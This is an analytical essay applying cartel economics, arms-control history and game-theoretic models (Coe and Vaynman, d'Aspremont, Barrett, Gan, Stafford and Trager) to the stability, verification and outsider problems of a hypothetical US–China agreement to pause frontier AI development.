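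Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is feasible for now because large data centres are hard to protect, chip supply chains are fragile and security at most AI companies is lax. Their proposal asks states not to harden their projects so drastically that rivals see it as an escalation. But a two-member club also has to stop third countries from stealing its models and methods, which lax security would allow. Each member would therefore have to protect its systems from theft by outsiders while leaving them vulnerable to sabotage by the other member.

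### Inspections that reveal too much

Better monitoring would ease most of these problems, but states rarely agree to it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this with a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors who look closely enough to rule out cheating may also learn how to win a war or an arms race against the country they are inspecting.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can arm in secret while the other watches. The arming state chooses whether to admit monitors, who raise the chance of detection. Monitoring must be good enough to make secret arming unattractive, which sets a minimum level of openness. It must also reveal so little else that the watching state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned, which sets a maximum. If the minimum exceeds the maximum, no agreement is possible. In the false-alarm example above,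 the minimum was a 12.5 percent chance of catching a cheat each round. Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their main model but note that they make agreements harder to sustain.

In the model, the two states could always reach an agreement if openness did not reduce their security, however tempting it was to cheat and however slow the response. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheats faces the same reaction it would have faced without an agreement, so the agreement puts the other side in no extra danger. In the AI game, a member whose partner saw it racing from the first day would get a payoff of 1.0 instead of 3.2. When the prize is decisive, patience does little to protect an agreement, but early enough detection could protect it, as long as both members prefer the agreement to an open race.

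History offers some support. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited battleships without inspections, because spies could easily see ships that large during the years it took to build them. The same powers failed to limit aircraft and armies. Civilian factories could switch quickly to military aircraft, so limits would have required inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak its defences were. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspections even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The security office that had concealed those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to have overthrown. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

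Inspectors at AI data centres would learn where the machines were, how they were powered and how they were guarded. A saboteur would need the same information. Supporters of MAIM think this mutual exposure helps keep the peace, but if Coe and Vaynman are right, it could lead a government to refuse to sign.

States can sometimes redesign an inspection so that it reveals less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere, at any time, then realised that it could not accept the same treatment. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles relied on narrower checks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors distinguished the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, by detecting the neutrons their warheads gave off. A third party that reports only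 whether each side is complying could also limit what the two sides learn about each other, if both trusted it. The United States reportedly penetrated the United Nations inspection team in Iraq, which would make that trust harder to earn.

### Whether AI can be inspected safely

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses are nearly indistinguishable, so inspectors would have to look very closely. AI is also used so widely across the economy and the armed forces that close inspection would expose much more than whether a country is complying. By contrast, inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe think inspectors verifying limits on a general AI model would probably need its algorithms, its training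 data and details of how the country uses it.

They propose that leading states and companies form a wider cartel that keeps military AI recognisable, for instance through special hardware or hidden digital markers. They say even this would work only if no member can keep a secret lead for long and a secret lead does not bring an overwhelming advantage. An agreement to restrain frontier AI would be most valuable to governments that doubt both assumptions.

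Part of Coe and Vaynman's argument applies less to a two-member club with a ceiling on capability, because the ceiling would cover civilian and military systems alike and inspectors would not have to tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman note that the powers of the 1930s could similarly have banned all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones. Violations would have been easy to spot, but the cost to the civilian economy might have been too high. A ceiling on AI would be expensive for the same reason. Inspectors would also still need to check computers that hold commercial and military secrets, so the problem of disclosure would remain.

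Verification researchers think they can reduce that problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that checks which protect confidential information may be especially feasible for large-scale AI. Like the neutron detector, these checks are meant to show whether a site complies while revealing little else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from military sites and other data centres, so that inspectors have less to see. It also suggests that AI systems could one day examine secret material and report only a verdict, though both governments would have to trust the AI. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre's machines and the outside world, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips.

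It is uncertain how much cheating these methods would detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates ordinary inspections of data centres as usable now, but they are labour-intensive and do not provide continuous monitoring. It cites earlier work judging that the most demanding audits, meant to catch active deception, were not yet feasible. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* adds that arms inspectors have relied on physical measurements, and that no comparable test can detect a harmful AI system before it does harm. Computing power is closer than capability to something inspectors can measure, but a limit on it becomes a poorer guide to danger as developers learn to do more with the same chips.

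Privacy-preserving checks also work best at sites that a country has declared. A member that suspected a hidden data centre would want to search places that could hold one, including military bases, where the trade-off is about as severe as it was at Saddam's palaces.

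## Theory of entry by outsiders

Inspecting the members cannot stop outsiders from entering, and the members' restraint makes entry more attractive. In the bottled-water market, a newcomer earns $900 a round if the two firms keep to their agreement. If the two firms competed and went on selling 40 each, the newcomer could earn at most $400, by selling 20. A newcomer whose spring cost $600 a round to run would therefore enter only if the cartel held.

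A pause in frontier AI has a similar effect. An outsider that is three years behind two racing countries, and advances as fast as they do, stays three years behind. If the two countries stop, the outsider catches up in three years and takes the lead with whatever it builds next. A slower outsider would also catch up, but later.

Outsiders also care about what happens after they enter. The third spring earns $1,200 a round if the cartel admits it as an equal, $900 if all three firms compete, and $400 if the first two keep selling 40 each. An outsider may not know which to expect, and a high price suggests that the existing firms cooperate. *Noncooperative Behavior by a Cartel as an Entry-Deterring Signal* models a market in which entry is more likely when the existing firms' profits are higher, so the threat of entry makes those firms compete harder.

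### Internal and external stability

A club is internally stable if no member gains by leaving it, and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining. d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, stated these conditions formally. In their model, k of n identical firms form a cartel and set the price, and the other firms sell as much as they like at that price. Each member earns π_d(k) and each outsider earns π_c(k). The cartel is stable if both of these hold:

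- Internal stability: π_c(k − 1) ≤ π_d(k). A member that left would become an outsider to a cartel with one member fewer.
- External stability: π_d(k + 1) ≤ π_c(k). An outsider that joined would become a member of a cartel with one member more.

Outsiders always earn more than members, because they get the high price without cutting their own output. A member may stay anyway, since leaving would lower the price. The table applies one of the paper's examples to a market of ten firms, where each would earn 100 in open competition.

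| Members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 101.0 | 102.0 |
| 3 | 102.3 | 104.7 |
| 4 | 104.2 | 108.5 |
| 10 | 133.3 | – |

Only the cartel of three is stable. A member's profit would drop from 102.3 to 102.0 if it left, and an outsider's would drop from 104.7 to 104.2 if it joined. A cartel of two would attract a third firm. d'Aspremont and colleagues prove that some stable cartel always exists when the number of firms is finite, but that cartel may achieve very little. In this example, the stable cartel raises its members' profits by 2 percent, whereas a cartel of all ten firms would raise them by 33 percent.

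Environmental treaties have the same weakness. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) found that treaties no third party can enforce do little when many countries share a resource. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) shows that fewer countries can sustain full cooperation as the total gains from it increase.

A simple version of Barrett's model shows why. Suppose a country that restrains itself gives up 5 and provides a benefit of 2 to every country, including itself. If three countries restrain themselves, each has a net gain of 1. If one of them left, the other two would lose by continuing, so they would stop and the country that left would lose its gain. This makes an agreement of three stable. An agreement of four is unstable because if one country left, the other three would continue, and the country that left would get 6 instead of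 3. If the benefit is 4 instead of 2, two countries are enough to make restraint worthwhile, and a third would do better by staying outside. In a world of ten countries, the two members would get 3 each and the outsiders 8 each, although restraint by all ten would have given everyone 35.

On this account the two countries could hold together without the rest, but an outsider in Barrett's model merely fails to contribute, whereas one outside AI programme could undo everything the members had achieved. A government that accepts this danger has more reason to join than a polluter does, because its own racing would destroy the safety it hoped to enjoy for free. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated would see only a chance to take the lead. If the capable outsiders are of this second kind, the club could be externally stable and still fail.

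The members can commit in advance to something that makes entry unattractive, punish countries that enter, admit them to the agreement, or pay outsiders to stay out.

### Deterring entrants in advance

A cartel can discourage entry by selling more than it would like, which keeps the price low. Economists call this limit pricing. Suppose the owner of the third spring must pay a fixed cost each round and expects the two existing firms to hold their output steady.

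| Newcomer's fixed cost per round | Joint output needed to keep it out | Each member earns |
|---|---|---|
| $900 | 60 | $1,800 |
| $625 | 70 | $1,750 |
| $400 | 80 | $1,600 |
| $100 | 100 | $1,000 |

Deterring a newcomer costs the members little when entry is expensive. When entry costs only $100, each member would earn $1,200 by admitting the newcomer and less by deterring it.

In AI, limit pricing would mean raising the ceiling so that outsiders have more catching up to do. The members would give up some of the safety that the club exists to provide, and they would have to give up more as AI became cheaper to develop.

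The threat also has to be believable. Once the third spring is open, the existing firms would do better to cut back than to keep flooding the market. Mason's *Entry, collusion, and capacity constraints* describes models in which Avinash Dixit addressed this problem by having firms sink capital before they compete. A large plant is cheap to use once a firm has paid for it, so a newcomer has reason to believe the firm will use it. The AI equivalent might be a reserve of computing power that the members could switch on if an outsider approached the ceiling. But either member could also use that reserve for a breakout.

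Maskin (1999) shows in *Uncertainty and entry deterrence* that a firm unsure about demand or costs must build more capacity to keep others out, which makes deterrence more expensive and so less often worthwhile. The United States and China would have only a rough idea of how much computing power an outsider needed to enter, and research could change that amount within months.

### Punishing entrants

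The members could instead wait and punish anyone who enters. Vasconcelos's *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets* describes a 1989 model by Joseph Harrington in which a cartel deters entry by threatening the kind of severe punishment that theorists had designed for members who cheat. If the threat works, the cartel never has to carry it out and can keep its price at the monopoly level.

Vasconcelos doubts that cartels often behave this way, partly because an entrant that earns nothing has a strong reason to report them to the antitrust authorities. The evidence from shipping is mixed. *Entry and Predation* (1996) examines British shipping cartels between 1879 and 1929, which admitted some newcomers without fighting them and were more likely to start price wars against those that were smaller, poorer or less experienced. An AI club that followed this pattern would be more likely to fight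 weaker outsiders, which pose less of a threat to it.

Members could deter entry more credibly by threatening to cut outsiders off from something they need than by threatening to resume racing, which would harm the members too. Barrett notes that the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, deters free riders with trade sanctions against countries that stay out, while the Kyoto Protocol on climate change has no such mechanism. Refusing to sell chips to non-members would work similarly, as long as they could not make or smuggle in enough chips.

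### Admitting a third member

Admission turns a rival into a partner, but it makes the agreement harder to keep. Suppose n firms compete on price and share a monopoly profit of M equally. Each earns M/n per round, or can cheat to take the whole of M once and nothing afterwards. The cartel holds if

(M/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ M, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The discount factor required to sustain the agreement is 1/2 for two firms, 2/3 for three and 3/4 for four. A firm with a discount factor of 0.6 would keep an agreement with one partner but break the same agreement with two, because with two partners it gives up a smaller share of the profit by cheating and captures more from the others.

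The effect is weaker when firms choose quantities. Vasconcelos gives the threshold as (n + 1)²/(n² + 6n + 1), which rises from 9/17 (0.53) for two firms to 4/7 (0.57) for three. The threshold for an AI agreement might fall anywhere in this range or outside it, depending on how much a single cheating party could take from the others.

A reputation for admitting newcomers can attract them. Under price competition, a firm enters only if it expects the cartel to admit it, because it could never recover its entry cost in a price war. A cartel can compromise by admitting newcomers slowly. In a 1994 model by Friedman and Jacques-François Thisse, which Vasconcelos summarises, entrants at first earn only slightly more than they would under competition, and their output grows until they are full partners. Plan A's Consortium, in which countries have different levels of membership, could work similarly.

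The members could also choose whom to admit. In *Weak Entrants Are Welcome*, Ashiya (2000) considers a firm that, acting alone, can keep out a weak entrant but not a strong one. The firm may do better to let the weak one in, because the more crowded market then discourages the strong one from entering. An AI club might likewise admit several middle powers early, which would leave a more capable holdout with fewer places to find chips, staff and customers.

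### Paying outsiders to stay out

The two water firms could pay the third $900 a round to keep its spring shut. Each would then have $1,350, more than the $1,200 it would earn after admitting the newcomer. But the payment gives others a reason to threaten entry, and paying a second claimant the same amount would leave each firm with $900.

Money has another drawback in a technology race. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, point out that a country can resume its research after receiving a lump sum. Regular payments may also fail. While the lagging country stands still, the leader pulls further ahead, has less to fear from it, and eventually stops paying. The lagging country can foresee this and may start racing while it still has a chance.

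Stafford and Trager propose that the leader share technology instead. The draft takes its title from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear energy while checking that they are not building weapons. In the model, two countries decide each round whether to do AI research:

- Research costs 1 a round. It may produce a discovery, and it may also cause an accident that harms both countries.
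- The countries split the benefits of knowledge they both have, while the leader keeps all the benefits of what it alone knows.
- Any discovery might turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race. The winner then receives a benefit in every later round and the loser pays a cost.

Under the deal, the lagging country does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the lagging country an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader shares every discovery except the final one. If either country breaks the deal, they stop cooperating for good. The leader is certain to win and has fewer accidents, and the lagging country gets tested technology without paying for research.

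Whether the deal holds depends on how far behind the lagging country is. If ordinary AI advances bring only small benefits, a large gap is enough, because a country far behind will take the deal or give up on its own. If they bring moderate benefits, the gap may have to be neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, the deal works only when the lagging country is two discoveries behind. At one discovery behind, it would rather race. At three or more, the leader is confident enough of winning to stop sharing. This middle range exists when discoveries come quickly, each is unlikely to be the decisive one, and the stakes are high enough to make the leader afraid of losing. If the penalty for losing is lowered from 4 to 1 in the same example, the leader refuses to share at any gap.

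The deal can survive without verification in some cases. In one extension, the lagging country can do research in secret and is exposed only if it causes an accident. That country still keeps the deal if transformative AI is many rounds away, or if accidents are likely or costly enough. In another, the leader can hide its discoveries, so it promises to share one at fixed intervals. The lagging country cannot tell a leader that is cheating from one that has discovered nothing, so the deal may collapse through bad luck. These results are limited because each extension removes monitoring of only one country and leaves the other observable.

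The model also differs from a two-member club because its leader keeps doing research, and new discoveries let it lose little by giving away old ones. Members that had paused would have a fixed stock to share, and an outsider that had received all of it would be at the ceiling, with no further discoveries to wait for. They could still offer computing power, access to AI services or a share of the income. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances while preserving access to current safe applications, which gives countries a continuing benefit without new discoveries.

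### Who pays to keep outsiders out

If one member keeps a third country out, both members benefit. Exclusion is therefore a public good, and each member would prefer the other to pay for it. Suppose that stopping chip smuggling costs 3 and is worth 2 to each member. Together they would gain 4 for a cost of 3, but neither would do it alone, because it would pay 3 to gain 2.

Economists disagree about how serious this problem is for firms. Gilbert and Vives (1986), in *Entry Deterrence and the Free Rider Problem*, find that firms do enough to deter entry and may do too much. In their model, firms deter entry by producing a lot, and production is profitable. If the two water firms must together sell 70 bottles to keep a newcomer out, the price is $50 however they divide the total. A firm that sells 40 earns $2,000 and one that sells 30 earns $1,500, so each wants to produce more of the 70 bottles.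 Sometimes both would earn more by cutting back and letting the newcomer in.

Waldman (1987), in *Noncooperative Entry Deterrence, Uncertainty, and the Free Rider Problem*, adds uncertainty about how much deterrence is enough. When firms know the exact amount, each can see that withholding its share would let the entrant in. Under uncertainty, a firm that spends slightly less raises the chance of entry only slightly, and its partner bears part of the loss. Waldman finds that firms then spend too little on some kinds of deterrence but not on others. According to Kovenock, in *Free riding in noncooperative entry deterrence with differentiated products*, uncertainty causes no free riding when firms deter entry through output, as in Gilbert and Vives's model.

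An AI club would need to deter outsiders both with computing power that could keep a member ahead of them and with policing, meaning export enforcement, intelligence work and diplomatic pressure. Each member would gladly provide the computing power because it is valuable in itself. Policing is mostly a burden, and nobody knows how much would be enough. The club would therefore tend to build too much computing power, making a breakout easier, and do too little of the policing that would make one unnecessary.

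Deterrence can also fail, according to Kovenock, when two firms would each help deter an entrant if the other did, but neither acts because each expects the other not to. They could avoid this by agreeing on contributions. *Entry Deterrence, Concentration, and Merger Policy* (Das Varma and De Stefano, 2022) suggests that an industry association could divide the cost in proportion to each firm's benefit. Antitrust law is an obstacle to firms that try this, but two governments could openly fund a joint enforcement body. They would still have to agree on who benefits more, and each would have reason to understate its fear of outsiders.

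### How entry encourages cheating

An outsider harms the members most when they hold back, because it would fall behind if they raced. Entry therefore lowers C, the payoff from mutual restraint, more than it lowers T or R. This increases the gain from cheating and reduces the value of the agreement that cheating would destroy, so restraint requires a higher discount factor. With the usual payoffs, if C falls from 2.5 to 2.0 and nothing else changes, the required discount factor rises from 0.32 to 0.55. If C falls to 1.5, it rises to 0.77.

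The prospect of entry can undermine an agreement before anyone enters. Vasconcelos studies two firms in a growing market that expect a third to arrive and plan to admit it to their cartel. In the bottled-water example, leaving growth aside, a firm that keeps the agreement in the last round before entry earns $1,800, and then $1,200 a round as one of three partners. If it cheats, it earns $2,025 and starts open competition, which makes the market less attractive and delays the newcomer. It then earns $1,600 a round until the newcomer arrives, more than the $1,200 it would earn in the three-firm cartel, and $900 a round afterward. Unless the firms are very patient, they cheat in that last round, and because both can foresee this, they cheat in every earlier round too. If the United States and China expected to admit a third country as an equal in 2033, each might prefer to resume racing before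 then, partly to keep that country behind.

The threat of entry can also help an agreement. Wiseman (2017), in *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?*, models firms that can drive each other into bankruptcy. If no new firm can enter, patient firms may start a price war at once and fight until at most one is left, because the survivor keeps the market. Possible entry makes winning less valuable and can make collusion easier. In AI, outsiders that could soon catch up would similarly reduce W, the value of winning. With a discount factor of 0.9 and restraint still worth 25, if W falls from 50 to 40, the minimum chance of success that would justify a breakout rises from 36 to 47 percent. This helps only if the winner could not also use its lead to keep the outsiders from catching up.

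An outsider's progress also gives each member an excuse to exceed the ceiling. A member could claim to be preparing to defend against a third country, and its partner would struggle to tell whether this was true. Even if both were sincere, each could mistake the other's preparations for the start of a breakout. Requiring both members to approve any response to an outsider would remove some of the ambiguity, but it would slow the response and let either member block it.

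Finally, a member can cheat through an outsider. It could secretly send chips, researchers or model weights (the files that contain a trained AI system) to a friendly country, and share in what that country built while the member's own data centres passed every inspection. This may gain the member less than cheating directly, but it may also be harder to detect. In the earlier example without false alarms, a detection chance of about 5 percent per round deters direct cheating. Deterring secret help that gains half as much still requires a chance of about 2.6 percent. A member whose own sites are closely watched would therefore cheat through an outsider if its partner could see almost nothing of what crossed the border. To prevent this, the club would have to monitor members' data centres and also their dealings with allies.

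## Formal models of a US–China AI agreement

A firm can often see its rival's prices, but a government cannot directly observe how long a secret AI project would take to become decisive. Gan's payoffs (T = 3.2, C = 2.5, R = 1.0, S = 0.6) are part of a larger model that derives this time from assumptions about computing power and research. Gan uses the model to work out how much monitoring an agreement would need and whether both governments would pay for it.

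### How fast a follower catches up

Gan's model starts when the leading country's AI can automate machine-learning engineering. At full speed, the leader would then need 18 months to build systems that surpass human scientists in every field. The other country, the follower, is six months behind.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Suppose the gap is 100 units, diffusion closes 13 percent of the remaining gap each month, and the follower's own research closes another 3.4 units. If the leader halts, the follower at first gains 16.4 units a month, a pace that would close the gap in about six months. But diffusion slows as the follower runs out of things to learn. With steady research, the time it needs is

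ln(1 + dG/a)/d,

where G is the gap, d is the share of it that diffusion closes each month, and a is the monthly progress from the follower's own research. This gives about 12 months, twice the apparent lead.

In Gan's full calibration, research also speeds up over time, and diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share, which follows from the AI Futures Project's judgments of the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time.

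A leader could therefore pause alone for up to 12 months without being overtaken. Gan estimates that doing so, while continuing safety research, would cut the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent. A mutual pause of the same length would cut it only slightly further, to 27 percent. An agreement helps mainly by allowing a longer pause, which would lower the chance to 7 percent after 24 months and 2.3 percent after 36. These figures assume that the danger ends once the first country finishes development. If the follower's programme stays dangerous until it finishes too, a 24-month pause leaves the chance at 79 percent.

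### How much monitoring an agreement needs

If the follower breaks out, the leader's response window is the time the follower needs to catch up, minus any delay in restarting the leader's programme. Gan simply assumes a 12-month window for a breakout by the leader.

At a review date, the leader proposes a level of monitoring and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both countries race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring and then choose whether to comply or secretly advance. Monitoring exposes a secret programme at a random time, at an average rate of m per month. If this happens within the response window w, the other country restarts its own programme and both get R. If it happens later, the cheating country gets T.

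The chance that the cheat escapes detection for the whole window is e^(−mw), so a country complies if

C ≥ e^(−mw)T + (1 − e^(−mw))R.

Solving for m gives the minimum monitoring that deters a breakout:

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)].

With Gan's payoffs, ξ is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. A 12-month window then requires 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. That rate would expose only 32 percent of breakouts in time, but this is enough because detection reduces the cheat's payoff by 2.2, and a 32 percent chance of losing 2.2 cancels the 0.7 it would gain if undetected.

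Both countries must also be willing to accept the monitoring. It lowers each country's payoff by 27m, where m is the number of findings a month. Cooperation is otherwise worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings a month. Gan calls this limit m_max. An agreement can hold only if ξ/w is no greater than m_max. Since ξ is 0.383, the response window w must be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when the window is that long.

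Deterring a breakout is much easier here than stopping one. At the minimum level of monitoring, a government that broke out anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Even the highest level of monitoring that both countries would pay for catches slightly less than half of breakouts at the start of the pause. The agreement therefore depends on each government judging correctly how much the other values winning. If either underestimates this, monitoring will probably not stop a breakout.

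### Why the agreement weakens with time

During the pause both countries stop advancing, so the visible gap stays the same, but they keep adding chips. In Gan's calibration, computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A secret programme launched in month 24 would have 16 times the computing power of one launched at the start, and its own research would run four times as fast. Because diffusion would be no faster, the catch-up time would fall by about half instead of three-quarters.

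| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Value of cooperation after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The agreement can't hold on these terms after month 18.9, when the window reaches the critical length of 6.89 months, but Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60 months.

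The last date at which cooperation is possible depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. Halving the cost reduces the critical window to 3.45 months and keeps cooperation possible through month 31.8. By then, Gan's 36-month pause would be due to end before a breakout could succeed. Doubling the cost raises the critical window to 13.79 months, longer than the window at the start, so the agreement never begins. The last date also falls to month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart its programme, and to month 10.9 if it needs two. The length of the full-speed takeoff matters little, since doubling it to 36 months moves the date only to month 19.1.

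These results depend on computing power continuing to grow. If the two countries froze their stock of chips as well as their research, the window in this model would stop shrinking. Plan A's joint control of new chip supply could impose the chip freeze, though at a high cost to both economies. Its research transparency could shrink the window, because faster diffusion helps a follower catch up. Gan finds that halving diffusion lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Transparency would therefore be worthwhile only if it made cheating considerably easier to detect.

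### Closely matched rivals

Gan's main example has a clear leader, and the agreement does worse without one. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it from breaking the agreement would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could at least start.

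If the countries are also equal in capability, any secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead. The outcome then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive, which Gan measures in months of full-speed progress.

| Lead needed to be decisive | Last date at which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| 6 months | Never |
| 9 months | Month 5.7 |
| 12 months | Month 12.4 |
| 18 months | Month 22.8 |

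*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reaches a similar result by a different method. In its model, each country either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When the countries are nearly equal, a small sprint could decide the winner, so mutual racing is the only equilibrium unless they consider a catastrophe very bad. If American and Chinese capabilities are as close as the public rankings suggest, Gan's main example is probably too optimistic.

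A clear leader can also make the agreement less durable. If the leader expected 55 percent of the control in an open race instead of half, and the same share under the agreement, the follower would gain less from cooperating and the last date would fall to month 10.8. At 60 percent, it would fall to month 2.9. The most durable agreement in the model is therefore one in which the follower is well behind but still expects to do well if the race resumes. These conditions may rarely occur together, and Gan does not link them.

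### Matched safety research

In Gan's baseline, the follower accumulates safety knowledge half as fast as the leader does at full speed. An agreement could require both countries to do the same safety research and verify that they did. Gan estimates that this would reduce the chance of catastrophe over a 36-month pause by 32 percent, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent.

Cutting the 10 percent risk in the payoff table by the same proportion lowers it to 6.8 percent and raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, and both countries will give up more to prevent it. The critical window falls to 5.44 months, and the last date moves from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

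This gain disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent. Gan thinks the extra cost could be small if the same inspections cover both. That seems optimistic, since counting chips will not show whether a safety team is doing useful work.

### When the danger is too high or too low

The payoffs assume a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race. The rest of Gan's model uses a more dangerous scenario, in which the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if the countries race from the start of the pause and 2.3 percent if the agreement lasts the full 36 months. One might expect the higher risk to make cooperation easier.

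At the start it does the opposite. A leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than join a race that would probably kill everyone. Its threat to restart therefore isn't credible, and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. In the payoff table, waiting becomes the better reply when the risk exceeds 53 percent, and here it is 80 percent.

Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, so the threat to resume racing becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation can then hold until month 10.4. For the first six months, the countries would need some other reason to comply, such as trust or the threat of sabotage.

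Lower danger would leave governments with much less to gain from cooperating. If unrestrained development carried a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the threat to race would be credible immediately, but the agreement would last only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 at half the monitoring cost. The 18.9-month result depends on governments seeing enough danger to make an agreement worthwhile, but not so much that they would refuse to race after a betrayal.

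Fudenberg and Koh are more optimistic about the effect of extreme danger. In one version of their model, each firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed time. At intermediate danger, a joint slowdown holds only if this delay is short enough, much as Gan's agreement needs a minimum response window. At high danger, the slowdown holds however long the delay, because a firm does not want to race even if nobody notices. In Gan's model, by contrast, extreme danger hurts the agreement because it deters the leader from responding, and the follower still wants to break out if the leader won't respond.

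### What Gan leaves out

The model's monitoring cost and payoffs are illustrative, so its dates do not predict how long a treaty would last. The model includes only two countries and assumes that every finding is true and public, which rules out the false alarms that occur in Green and Porter's cartels. It also assumes that monitoring costs only resources, although Coe and Vaynman argue that the main drawback of monitoring is what it reveals to an enemy.

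The game also covers one review period at a time, so a government's payoff from complying today leaves out the value of the later cooperation this makes possible. That future value is what sustains cartels in Friedman's model. Gan says repeated renewal could make an agreement easier to keep and false findings could make it harder. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

A more basic doubt is whether being overtaken is decisive, as the payoffs assume. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheated from the first day and went unanswered for all 36 months would overtake the paused leader. It would then lose the benefit of diffusion and have to rely on its own research, which runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace. The leader would restart on schedule and still finish first, in month 39.6. Unless the follower could use its temporary lead, it would have much less reason to cheat than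 the payoffs imply.

### Adding an outsider to the model

Gan does not consider outsiders, but the formulas give a rough idea of what an outsider would do. The illustrative calculations below do not come from Gan's paper.

Suppose an outside programme raises the chance of catastrophe under mutual restraint from 10 to 15 percent and changes nothing else. C falls to 0.85 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.35. The temptation ξ rises to ln(2.2/1.35) = 0.488, and the highest monitoring rate the members will accept falls to 1.35/27 = 0.05 findings a month. The critical window is then 9.8 months. By interpolation between Gan's published windows, cooperation can hold only until about month 8. If the outside programme raised the risk to slightly more than 18 percent, the agreement could not start.

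T and R would stay fixed if the members, by racing, left the outsider too far behind to matter. But the outsider might instead add the same risk, say five percentage points, whatever the members did, and the result would then reverse.

| | C | T | R | Critical window (months) | Last date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outsider | 2.50 | 3.20 | 1.00 | 6.9 | Month 18.9 |
| Outsider adds risk only under mutual restraint | 2.35 | 3.20 | 1.00 | 9.8 | About month 8 |
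| Outsider adds the same risk in every case | 2.35 | 2.95 | 0.85 | 6.1 | About month 23 |

In the last row, everyone is worse off, yet the agreement lasts longer because the added risk of catastrophe makes cheating relatively less attractive. A country with full control has more to lose in a catastrophe than one that shares control, so the same added risk lowers a successful cheat's payoff by 0.25 but a cooperating member's by only 0.15.

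The middle row seems closer to the problem of fast followers, since a pause lets them catch up. It is incomplete, because racing members would also produce discoveries for outsiders to copy. An outsider could also take a share of control, which would lower the payoffs further.

The outsider would probably become dangerous some time into the pause, when the window has already shrunk. Suppose it adds no risk until month 12 and then adds five points, but only under restraint. The window by then is 8.6 months and the members would need 9.8, so the agreement would stop being sustainable at that point.

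### A slower race instead of a pause

Gan assumes that the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) examines when that is true. In this RAND model, two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can substitute for human thinking on most tasks of economic or military importance. One country is certain to reach AGI first and receives A, while the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the other has a chance x of being first, where x is less than one half. Otherwise their chances are equal. If either accelerates, the added danger reduces both countries' payoffs by c.

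When its rival stays on the baseline route, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and pays c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the left side is 2. At a cost of 1, accelerating is better whatever the rival does. At a cost of 3, each country prefers the baseline route as long as the other takes it too. The second case is a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is dangerous enough to be a game of this kind, which they call a trust dilemma.

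Mutual racing remains an equilibrium in the RAND model however large c is, because of the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. Once one country accelerates, both suffer the full cost, so the other may as well accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing this assumption could change the countries' choices. In the models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh, a country does hold back while its rival races if the danger is great enough.

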